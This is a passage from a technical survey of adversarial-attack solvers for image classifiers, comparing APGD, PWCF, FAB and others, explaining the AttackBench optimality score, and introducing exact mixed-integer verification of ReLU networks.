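Restarts would help less on an image than they do in this example. Suppose the input has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the scores depend only on the first two. A random start in the ball typically changes the gap between A and B by about 0.04, but the gap must change by 0.6 for B to take the lead, so almost every start would lead to A. Real networks are not linear, so restarts can help more than this suggests, and Croce and Hein note that most solvers benefit from them, especially on models trained for robustness. But a targeted run at each class in turn would find B without relying on a lucky start.

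#### The same failure in real networks

With a thousand classes, running a solver against every class takes too long, so the choice of targets matters. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that, for a linear classifier under ℓ2, the nearest wrong class is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient length, where both the gap and the gradient are differences from the true class. This generalizes the example, where the ratio is 1/1 for A and 1.6/2 for B, so B is nearer.

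The solver MALT computes this ratio for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and runs targeted APGD against the nine that rank best by it. AutoAttack instead targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

On nine models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT fooled the network on every image that AutoAttack did, and robust accuracy measured with MALT was at most 0.07 points lower. So once a solver has tried nine targets, ignoring a nearer class seldom changes whether it fools the network. The experiments don't show how often it changes the radius the solver finds, because MALT ran at a fixed perturbation budget.

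A solver can also move in the wrong direction when there is only one rival class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which the scores of the true class and its rival both fall as x increases from 0. The true class's score falls faster, so the margin loss rises with x. A solver that follows the increasing loss ends at x = 2, where the classifier is still correct. Raising the rival's score would require moving the other way, but the true class's larger gradient outweighs the rival's.

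### Many equally good perturbations

Two solvers that succeed at the same budget can still return different perturbations. In the two-dimensional example with a budget of 0.9, every point of the disc with x₂ above 0.8 fools the network. These points form a thin cap with its base from (−0.41, 0.8) to (0.41, 0.8) and its top at (0, 0.9). The cap shrinks to a single point as the budget falls to 0.8.

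Liang and colleagues use a similar picture, with an ℓ1 ball, to explain why the fixed-budget problem can have infinitely many solutions when the budget exceeds the robustness radius. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every adversarial point in the ball is a global maximum. Ordinary margin loss has only one maximum in the example, at (0, 0.9). PWCF, however, limits the margin loss to 0.01, so nearly all the adversarial points in the ball tie for the maximum.

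Budgets larger than the radius are common in practice. On one CIFAR-10 model under ℓ1, half of the radii that PWCF found were below 7.3, while the usual budget is 12.

Solutions of the minimum-perturbation problem all have the same size, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the robustness radius is a more reliable measure than robust accuracy. This reasoning holds for exact solutions, but a solver that stops at (1, 0) in the example still returns the wrong radius, and ties are not the cause.

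Having many solutions also does not by itself make a verdict unreliable, because a solver needs to find only one of them. The hard images are those whose radius is just below the budget, because they have few solutions. In the example, the cap fills 2.2% of the disc at a budget of 0.9 but less than 0.1% at 0.81.

#### Sparse and dense perturbations

Liang and colleagues compared perturbations by how widely they spread over the image. Their measure is

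‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂

If a perturbation changes k values by equal amounts, the measure is √k. It ranges from 1, when only one value changes, to √n, when all n values change equally. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, √n is about 388. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 0.8) scores 1 and (0.41, 0.8) scores 1.35, although both perturbations fool the network within the same budget.

They computed the measure for 500 ImageNet-100 images. For the fixed-budget runs they chose a normally trained network, so that each solver succeeded on every image and failed runs could not distort the comparison. They published the results as histograms, which differ in several ways:

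- The norm had a clear effect with every solver. Perturbations became denser from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞.
- The solver mattered under the same norm and loss. PWCF's values were more spread out than APGD's on the fixed-budget problem, and more spread out than FAB's on the minimum-perturbation problem.
- Switching between cross-entropy and margin loss changed the histograms too, more for PWCF than for APGD.

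The choice of loss has no consistent effect on how sparse the perturbation is. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues report that PWCF's changes to a photograph of a fish under ℓ2 were more concentrated near zero with margin loss than with cross-entropy, and that the opposite was true under ℓ1.

PWCF's capped loss may explain part of the variety in the perturbations it finds, because the cap lets PWCF stop at any misclassification, while APGD keeps increasing the loss. The cap cannot explain why PWCF differs from FAB, because the minimum-perturbation problem they both solve has no loss to cap. PWCF's random starting points might contribute to that difference, but the experiments do not test this.

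The same paper reports that LPA and PWCF produced different patterns under LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the section on penalty methods. LPA's perturbations resembled those of APGD under ℓ2, the norm that LPIPS applies to the network's activations. PWCF's pattern changed when ℓ1 replaced ℓ2 as that inner norm.

### One image, many runs

Different random choices can lead the same solver to different perturbations. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the predicted class, without gradients or scores. It starts from a random-noise image that the network misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping those that stay adversarial, so that the image approaches the original. Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one image, and the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations.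 Because these were similar in size, comparing only the radius would have shown close agreement.

The restarts of Mądry and colleagues, described in the first section, are the fixed-budget counterpart. The peaks they reached lay at angles close to 90° from one another, about what one would expect of random directions in thousands of dimensions. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss fell by a constant factor in the middle, so the peaks were distinct rather than points on one plateau. Even in the middle, the loss stayed well above its value at a random point.

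Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, repeated a simple local search at least 100 times per image. The search picks a random pixel value, raises it by a small step and keeps the change if the loss does not fall. Once the network misclassifies the image, the search reduces the changed values one at a time, each as far as it can without restoring the correct classification. For many images, the runs returned perturbations that differed in both pattern and size. They conclude that the problem has many local optima.

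That conclusion may be right, but this search could vary just as much on a problem with only one optimum. The three-pixel linear classifier from the first section, for example, has a gap of 0.6 to close and slopes of 1, 2 and 2. The search could end at (0, 0.3, 0), with an ℓ2 size of 0.3, or at (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), with a size of 0.24. At either point, lowering any single changed pixel makes the classifier right again, so the search stops. But the problem is convex, and its only optimum has a size of 0.2, the true radius. The experiment is better evidence that the result of this search depends on its random choices.

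#### Recognising a solver by its perturbations

Some solvers leave a recognisable pattern. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues trained a network to identify the method behind a perturbation. The options were PGD, DeepFool, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of the Carlini–Wagner solver, a method that changes only a square patch, and no perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the network was right 94.2% of the time when it received both the adversarial image and the perturbation, and 57.5% of the time when it received only the image.

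Much of this accuracy may come from the set-up, because the methods used different norms and settings, and a patch is easy to spot. Comparing PGD with the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner solver is a fairer test, because both used the same norm and three budgets. The network recognised 99.9% of PGD's perturbations and 71.6% of the Carlini–Wagner solver's. On Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 classes and larger images, the figures were 99.7% and 92.7%. The two solvers also used different losses and step sizes, so the pattern may come from either or both.

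None of these comparisons shows which solver comes closest to the optimal perturbation, because nobody knows the optimal perturbation for a large network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses toy models, for which a formula gives the optimal perturbation. The paper uses cosine similarity to compare each solver's direction with the formula's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the largest model, PGD under ℓ2 scored 0.97 (an angle of about 14°). SPSA, which estimates gradients from small trial changes, scored 0.79 (about 38°), and the random-search solver Square Attack scored 0.55 (about 57°).

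### Comparing verdicts: APGD and PWCF

Liang and colleagues ran APGD and PWCF on the same models with the same budgets, using both cross-entropy (CE) and margin loss for each solver. The three CIFAR-10 models had been trained to resist perturbations in the norm used to test them, and the ImageNet-100 model to resist perceptual perturbations. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger solver. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstood all four runs.

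| Images, norm and budget | APGD, CE | APGD, margin | PWCF, CE | PWCF, margin | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

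With margin loss, the two solvers differ by at most 0.6 points. On ImageNet-100 under ℓ2, the two cross-entropy runs differ by 0.06 points. But the four runs together lower robust accuracy to 40.46%, almost two points below the strongest single run, APGD with cross-entropy. So on about 2% of the images, that run found no adversarial example but at least one of the others did.

Two runs with similar robust accuracy can still disagree on many images. On the same ImageNet-100 test, robust accuracy was 42.44% for APGD with cross-entropy, 44.06% with margin loss and 40.86% with both runs combined. So 1.58% of the images were misclassified only in the margin-loss run and 3.20% only in the cross-entropy run. The two runs therefore disagreed on 4.78% of the images, about three times the gap between their robust accuracies.

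Changing the solver made less difference than changing the loss. With both losses, PWCF left 40.60% of the images correctly classified, and APGD left 40.86%. PWCF succeeded on 0.40% of the images where APGD failed, and APGD succeeded on 0.14% where PWCF failed. This comparison somewhat understates the difference between the solvers, because each had two attempts at every image.

Liang and colleagues take the lower combined figures as a sign that APGD and PWCF find complementary solutions, but chance may account for part of the gain. Both solvers start from random points, so a second run with the same loss would also change some verdicts, as in the two-dimensional example. Without repeat runs, the table does not show how much of the gain comes from using a different solver and how much from making another attempt.

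#### When a solver fails outright

PWCF with cross-entropy was almost ineffective under ℓ∞, lowering the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 90.81% to 88.71%. Liang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the imbalance between loss and constraints described in the previous section. The imbalance is worse with cross-entropy than with margin loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, while the gradient of margin loss with respect to the scores keeps a constant scale.

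PWCF's results also changed between two versions of the work. Liang and colleagues tested the same models at the same budgets in their 2022 workshop paper. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where lower figures are better for the solver, PWCF went from 73.6% in that paper to 88.71% in the later one with cross-entropy, and from 72.8% to 68.20% with margin loss. The earlier version capped cross-entropy at 10 instead of ln K, and clipped the pixels to the box instead of treating the box as a constraint. The two papers do not show which change was responsible.

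The combined result for APGD and PWCF barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.26%. Scionis and colleagues warn that different configurations of one solver may return different solutions for the same image. Here the difference between configurations was larger than the difference between APGD and PWCF with margin loss.

### Comparing radii: FAB and PWCF

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with FAB on the minimum-perturbation problem, using 88 CIFAR-10 images and a similar number from ImageNet-100. For each image, they subtracted FAB's radius from PWCF's, so a negative difference means PWCF found a smaller perturbation.

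| Images and norm | FAB, mean radius | PWCF, mean radius | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | −1.89 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | −0.019 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 435.4 | 408.1 | −27.31 | 70.55 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | −0.042 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

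(The CIFAR-10 figures under ℓ∞ contain a small inconsistency, since two equal means cannot have a mean difference of 0.0008.)

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the mean radii differ by about 2%, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25, a quarter of a typical radius and thirteen times the mean difference. Neither the standard deviation nor the median difference of −0.015 shows whether the solvers disagree on most images or only a few. The standard deviation would be about the same if most images differed by around a quarter of the radius in one direction or the other, or if the solvers agreed exactly on 84 images and differed by about 1.2 on the other four.

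Any radius a solver finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so if FAB returns 1.0 for an image and PWCF returns 1.25, PWCF's result is at least 0.25 too large, and FAB's may be too large as well. If each solver returns a much larger radius than the other on some images, neither is reliable on single images, even if their averages match closely.

The averages do not show which solver is better under ℓ2. With 88 images and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.027, which is larger than the difference. On ImageNet-100, PWCF has the smaller mean radius but the larger median, 6.88 against 6.81. Liang and colleagues describe PWCF as better on average under both ℓ1 and ℓ2, but only the ℓ1 results clearly support this, with a mean difference of more than three standard errors on both sets of images.

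Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet-100, FAB has the advantage instead. Its mean radius is 0.0009 smaller than PWCF's, about four standard errors, but the median difference is only 0.00002. The two solvers therefore almost agree on a typical image, and most of the gap in the means comes from a minority of images where PWCF returned much larger radii.

Two runs of the same solver can also give inconsistent results. In the ℓ1.5 test from the previous section, PWCF succeeded on one image at 0.8 times the radius it had returned. Liang and colleagues repeated the test on 60 images under ℓ8, a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The second run succeeded at the smaller budget on four images, for a robust accuracy of 93.33%. For each of these four, the radius PWCF first returned was at least 25% larger than the robustness radius.

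### Perceptual distance: LPA, PPGD and PWCF

Solvers' verdicts differ most under the perceptual distance LPIPS. Liang and colleagues tested PWCF against three solvers from Laidlaw and colleagues: LPA, its faster variant Fast-LPA, and the projected-gradient method PPGD. The tests used the 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images and the usual budget of 0.5.

This budget is far larger than the minimum radii. When PWCF solved the minimum-perturbation problem for 85 of the images, every radius it found was well below 0.5. A good solver should therefore succeed on practically every image, and most failures in the table are due to the solver. "Violations" is the share of results outside the constraints, and "success" is the share of all images for which the result was both feasible and adversarial.

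| Solver | Success, margin | Success, CE | Violations, margin | Violations, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCF | 100% | 93.6% | 0% | 0.62% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 80.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 73.8% |
| PPGD | 38.5% | 25.5% | 0% | 5.44% |

With margin loss, PPGD failed on more than 60% of the images, even though PWCF found a feasible adversarial perturbation for all of them. Someone who ran only PPGD could have wrongly concluded that the model was fairly robust. Margin loss did better than cross-entropy with every solver, raising LPA's success rate from 80.5% to 97.0%.

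A test that ignored the budget could rank Fast-LPA above LPA. If all of Fast-LPA's invalid results with margin loss fooled the network, its success rate on that test would be 98.4%, compared with 97.0% for LPA.

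## Comparing solvers on equal terms

Papers that introduce a solver usually report that it beats its predecessors, but their results are rarely comparable because each paper chooses its own models, settings and compute limits. AttackBench, a benchmark from 2024, reran many of the solvers described so far under the same rules. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations on nine models and scored each by how close its radii came to the smallest that any of them found.

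### What makes published comparisons unfair

Suppose solvers A and B return these radii for three images:

| Image | Solver A | Solver B | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a budget of 0.15, A fools the network on one image and B on none. At 0.4, A still fools it on one image, but B fools it on two. B also has the smaller median radius, 0.3 against 0.5. A would therefore rank first in a paper that reports success at a budget of 0.15, and B in one that reports the median. Papers on fixed-budget solvers mostly report success at a fixed budget, and papers on minimum-perturbation solvers report the median or mean radius.

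Comparisons can also be unfair because solvers get different amounts of computation. Papers often give every solver the same number of iterations, but an iteration of DDN or FMN takes two queries, while an iteration of FAB takes about twelve on a ten-class problem. Restarts and searches for a penalty weight multiply the number of queries further.

The code may also return the wrong point. DDN, FMN and PDPGD cross the decision boundary repeatedly, so the last point of a run is often correctly classified, or farther from the image than an earlier adversarial example. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2022) showed that some implementations return the last point anyway. If a solver finds a perturbation of size 0.27 but ends the run at 0.29, these implementations return the larger one.

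Researchers often run rival solvers from public libraries without checking the code against the original. Carlini found serious flaws in the code of DeepSec, a 2019 benchmark that compared 16 solvers on 13 models at a single budget.

### How AttackBench runs a solver

AttackBench runs each solver's code unchanged but places the model inside a wrapper, which passes inputs to the model and counts every forward and backward pass as one query. The wrapper counts queries separately for each image, even when the solver processes images in batches. The limit is 2,000 queries per image, which allows 1,000 iterations for a solver that uses one forward and one backward pass per iteration.

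Stopping a solver as soon as one image reached its query limit could crash the solver or cut short its work on other images. The wrapper therefore lets the solver keep running but stops giving it useful information about that image. Later forward passes on the image return a correct prediction, and later backward passes return a gradient of zero.

The wrapper also keeps the smallest adversarial perturbation that the solver tries, even if the solver returns a different point. The benchmark therefore compares search methods and avoids the last-point problem. Without the wrapper, the same code may give a larger radius than the benchmark results suggest.

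AttackBench runs fixed-budget solvers inside a search over ε like the one in the section on APGD. It tries ten budgets per image and divides the 2,000 queries among them, which leaves APGD about 100 iterations at each. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner solver run 10,000 iterations for each weight by default, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the runs to fit the whole search for the weight within the 2,000 queries.

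AttackBench uses the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 photographs from ImageNet. It identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from the pixels, so later users can confirm they have the same images.

It also records how often each solver succeeds with no limit on perturbation size. This figure should be 100%, because an unlimited perturbation can turn any image into any other. A lower figure suggests a fault in the code or settings, or a solver that does not work on that model.

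### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest radius that any solver in the pool found. These radii give the pool's best robustness curve. The budget at which this curve reaches zero, ε₀, equals the largest of these radii. The optimality score of a solver on one model is

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unperturbed images, A is the area under the solver's own robustness curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the pool's best curve. A solver that finds no adversarial perturbations leaves the accuracy at ρ for every budget, so its area is ρε₀ and its score is 0. A solver that matches the pool's best radius on every image scores 1.

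The area under a robustness curve is the average radius, with any radius above ε₀ counted as ε₀. In the three-image example, ε₀ is 0.6. If the network classifies all three unperturbed images correctly, ρ is 1, and the calculation is:

| | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.400 | 0.200/0.267 = 0.75 |
| Solver B | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.367 | 0.233/0.267 = 0.875 |
| Best of both | (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.333 | 1 |

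A's radius of 1.0 for image 3 counts as 0.6, the same as B's. A would have scored the same if it had found the smaller perturbation or had found none, because under this formula a solver's result on the hardest image doesn't affect its score.

That image still matters, because it sets ε₀. Suppose we add a fourth image for which both solvers return 3.0. The scores rise to 0.925 for A and 0.988 for B, although the results on the other three images are unchanged. A score of 98% therefore does not mean that a solver's radii are within 2% of the best ones, and scores on different models are not strictly comparable.

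AttackBench nevertheless averages the scores over models, weighting each model equally, and ranks the solvers separately for each norm and dataset. Averaging at least keeps a solver from ranking first only because it suits one network.

### The leading solvers

The nine models are five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including one undefended model for each. This table gives the three best solvers in each ranking, with average scores in per cent:

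| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

(σ-zero and VFGA are solvers made for ℓ0, and BIM is an early form of PGD. Cinà and colleagues count 20 solvers, though their list has 22 entries. They also report 815 runs, although the runs they itemise add up to 650.)

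Only ℓ0 has a clear winner. In most of the other rankings the leaders are within a point of each other, and on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 the top five span 2.1 points. APGD does as well as solvers built for the minimum-perturbation problem, even though it splits its queries across ten budgets. No solver reaches 100%, so even the leaders missed smaller perturbations that other solvers in the pool found.

Nearly all the top solvers normalise the gradient or keep only its signs, so the length of a step does not depend on how steep the loss is. Most also shorten their steps during the run, and no first-placed solver uses a fixed step size. Few use momentum or the Adam optimiser. The solvers differ in many other ways, so these patterns don't prove that any one feature causes a high score.

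Solvers can rank differently by query count than by running time. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD used fewer queries per image than PDPGD (about 1,370 versus about 2,000) but took three times as long. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to APGD's original code and to the search over ε. Of the libraries they tested, only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget solver use a different ε for each image in a batch, which an efficient search requires.

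Members of the AttackBench team also created σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA and AdvLib. AttackBench scores every solver with the same formula and its code is public, so others can check the ranking, but the team chose the models and the query cap.

### Rankings on single models

DDN and APGD tie at 92.9 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, but their scores on the five models differ. The table also includes three solvers under ℓ1. The figures are for AdvLib's implementations, except for APGD (the original code) and DDN (Foolbox).

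| CIFAR-10 model | DDN, ℓ2 | APGD, ℓ2 | PDPGD, ℓ1 | ALMA, ℓ1 | FAB, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96 | 97 | 83 |
| Trained to be provably robust | 88.7 | 81.1 | 91 | 55 | 74 |
| Trained to resist unseen solvers | 97.9 | 96.6 | 93 | 87 | 90 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 83.2 | 92.8 | 90 | 17 | 2 |
| Trained on perturbed and extra images | 96.6 | 96.0 | 97 | 96 | 88 |

DDN is ahead by 7.6 points on the provably robust model, while APGD is ahead by 9.6 on the one with obfuscated gradients. DDN would lead the average by 2.4 points without the obfuscated model, and APGD would lead by 1.9 without the provably robust one. The order therefore depends on which five models are chosen, while chance in the choice of images matters little because there are thousands per model.

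ALMA is one of the best solvers on the undefended model but one of the worst on the model with obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Under ℓ2, it came first on the model trained with extra images, with a score of 98.4, but scored 37.6 on the model with obfuscated gradients.

FAB scored only 2, even though it fooled the obfuscated model on 96% of images when perturbation size was unlimited. Almost all of its perturbations must therefore have been close to ε₀ or larger, too large to lower the part of the curve that counts toward the score. Success rates alone would not have revealed this problem. The original FAB code did slightly better, with a score of 10 and a success rate of 92%.

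The likely cause is FAB's reliance on the tangent plane. The obfuscated model keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes, so the slope at one point is a poor predictor of where the boundary lies. DeepFool uses the same approximation, and all three versions scored about 1 on this model under ℓ2. FAB scored 1.2 there with AdvLib's code. On the undefended model, FAB scored 96.9.

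The Carlini–Wagner solver's scores varied as much under ℓ∞. AdvLib's version scored 94.9 on the model trained with extra images and 0.6 on the model trained to resist unseen solvers, even though it eventually fooled the second model on every image.

### One algorithm, several implementations

The choice of code can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9 with the original code and about 26 with the version in ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points at each perturbation budget, which is five in ART and one in the original. The ART version therefore uses up its queries before the search reaches the smaller budgets. If each start takes as long as a full run of the original, the query limit allows ART to test only two of the ten budgets.

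ART's APGD scores low here because its default use of additional starting points is combined with a search over ε and a strict query limit. The score is weak evidence of how it would perform at a single fixed ε with no query limit. The additional starting points would probably make it stronger in that setting, since most solvers benefit from restarts.

The gaps on ImageNet are almost as large. Under ℓ2, APGD scored 95.9 with AdvLib and 36.2 with the original code. Under ℓ∞, it scored 97.0 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss.

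The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The same defaults applied on CIFAR-10, where the original code did slightly better than AdvLib. Averaged over the five models in the appendix, the original code scored 92.9 against AdvLib's 90.8 under ℓ2, and 97.5 against 96.2 under ℓ∞. Liang and colleagues also found only small differences between cross-entropy and margin loss with APGD on ImageNet-100. Some other difference in the code, or in how it interacted with the search over ε, probably contributed.

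The appendix contains several more cases under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. These are averages over the five models:

| Solver | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
| PGD | TorchAttacks, 83.0 | AdvLib, 54.7 |
| BIM | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |

No library is consistently best. AdvLib has one of the best versions of APGD but a poor version of PGD under ℓ2. Foolbox's FMN is far behind under ℓ2, but under ℓ1 it matches the original to the nearest point on all five models.

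Even rounding can change a solver's score. AdvLib's DDN scored 82.4 on the model trained to resist unseen solvers, while a variant labelled "NQ", apparently for "no quantisation", scored 98.0. Rounding to the 256 levels of a stored image enlarges some perturbations and stops others from fooling the model. Both effects hurt results most when the perturbations are small.

Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner solver also make extra backward passes that are easy to overlook. They compute the gradient of the margin loss by taking the gradient of each logit separately and subtracting, which needs two backward passes where one would do. The counts for ART's Carlini–Wagner solver fit this pattern. On the undefended model under ℓ2, it used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8, while AdvLib's version used 999 of each and scored 96.0.

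Some code did not run properly. The original code of BB, a boundary-following solver, crashes unless every starting point is already misclassified. Foolbox's FMN can crash during the projection step under ℓ0, and the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool fails on certain class labels. The TorchAttacks version of APGD stopped after one forward pass when given batches of 128 images, but it was among the best, at 98.5, in a separate ℓ∞ test that used one image at a time.

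The published scores of implementations with very low success rates are unreliable. In the last case above, APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it cannot have found any perturbation. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended model presumably came from images that the model already got wrong. The formula gives such a run a score of 0, but the appendix lists 66.2. Similarly, the TorchAttacks version of FAB fooled the obfuscated model on only 35% of images under ℓ1, but its listed score is 54, far above the original version's 10. The leaders in the table above succeeded on nearly every image, except VFGA, whose success rate on ImageNet was 63.6%.

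### Default settings and tuning

AttackBench runs almost every solver with its default settings. This is how most people use them, and it prevents anyone from tuning a favourite solver more carefully than the rest. But a low score may reflect poor defaults instead of a poor method. For example, FAB's median ℓ1 radius on one model more than doubled with one setting for all images instead of the best setting for each.

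*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) treats FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule as choices to make for each model. The fuller version from 2024, *HO-FMN*, automates the search:

1. The user lists the losses, optimisers and schedules to try. Each combination is one configuration of FMN.
2. For each configuration, the program runs FMN with several random settings, such as different initial step sizes, and records the median radius each time.
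3. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the median radius for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. It tries the settings most likely to improve on the best result so far, updates the predictions and repeats.
5. It runs the best configurations on the images under test.

The search minimises the median because a few failed images can distort the mean. It has to start from scratch for each model, since the best settings for one may be poor for another.

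HO-FMN also replaces FMN's ℓ2 step length with one that suits the norm, so under ℓ∞ every pixel value moves by the same amount. It drops FMN's initial estimate of the distance to the boundary. In preliminary tests, that estimate made the early steps more efficient but hardly changed the final result.

On 12 robust models, the tuned solver found smaller perturbations than the solvers it was compared with. Tuning is legitimate in a robustness test, even on the images under test, because the size of any adversarial perturbation the solver finds is still a valid upper bound on the radius. But a fair comparison between solvers would count the queries used for tuning or give the other solvers as many extra queries. Ten configurations with 30 trials each, for example, would take 300 runs of FMN before the final one.

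### The query cap and the pool

A limit of 2,000 queries affects solvers unequally. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, FAB ran for roughly 160 iterations, while DDN and FMN ran for 1,000. On ImageNet, a version of FAB that computes a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes would reach the limit before finishing its second iteration. Cinà and colleagues chose the limit because 1,000 steps are usually enough for convergence, but 2,000 queries cover 1,000 steps only if a solver uses no more than two per step. The ranking also doesn't show which solver is best under a limit of 200 or 20,000 queries.

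Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttackBench, raised the related objection in 2026 that an equal query allowance wastes queries on solvers that have already stopped improving. They also object to scoring each solver in isolation, because a solver with a mediocre average may find the smallest perturbation on images where higher-scoring solvers fail.

The score also depends on which solvers are in the pool, so adding one can reverse the order of two others. Suppose a third solver, C, returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35 for the three images in the earlier example. The best radius for image 3 falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and so does ε₀. A now scores 0.83 and B 0.67, although their results are the same as before. B had scored higher than A because of image 2, where A's radius of 0.5 now counts as only 0.35. C scores 0, even though it found the smallest perturbation for image 3.

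With thousands of images, a single new result rarely matters this much, unless it concerns the image that sets ε₀. But the scores are always provisional, because AttackBench recalculates all of them against the new best curve when it adds a solver. It stores each solver's radii, so it doesn't need to rerun the others.

The public ranking does not seem to have grown much. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2024 findings without new scores, and in August 2025 the project's website, AttackBench, still listed the same 102 implementations and nine models. Scionis and colleagues (2026) use the score under the name Attack Optimality Index, but with a pool of seven solvers, a cap of 1,000 queries per run and 30 models. A score of 98% in their results measures closeness to a different curve than the same score in the 2024 ranking.

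## How close the solvers come to the true minimum

Solvers can agree on a radius and all be wrong. In the two-dimensional example, FMN and the untargeted hinge penalty both move toward class A and return 1.00, although the true radius is 0.80. A whole pool of solvers can make the same error, and AttackBench's optimality score would not reveal it because it only compares each solver with the best of the pool.

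Researchers can even build such blind spots on purpose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, some with planted counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. Measuring a solver's real error therefore requires the true minimum, which exact solvers can compute for small networks.

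### How an exact solver works

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the minimum-perturbation problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its solver, MIPVerify, handles networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. The linear layers fit into such a program directly, so only the ReLUs need special treatment.

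Let v be the number that enters a ReLU and h = max(v, 0) the number that leaves it. Suppose v can range from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. MIPVerify adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ v

h ≤ u · a

h ≤ v − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal v. The constraints together therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. A ReLU whose input never changes sign is called stable. It either always outputs zero or always outputs v, so it needs no variable a.

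Under ℓ∞, the program minimises t, the largest change allowed to any pixel, as PWCF does, and requires a wrong class to score at least as high as the true class. The objective can also be made linear under ℓ1, but it is quadratic under ℓ2.

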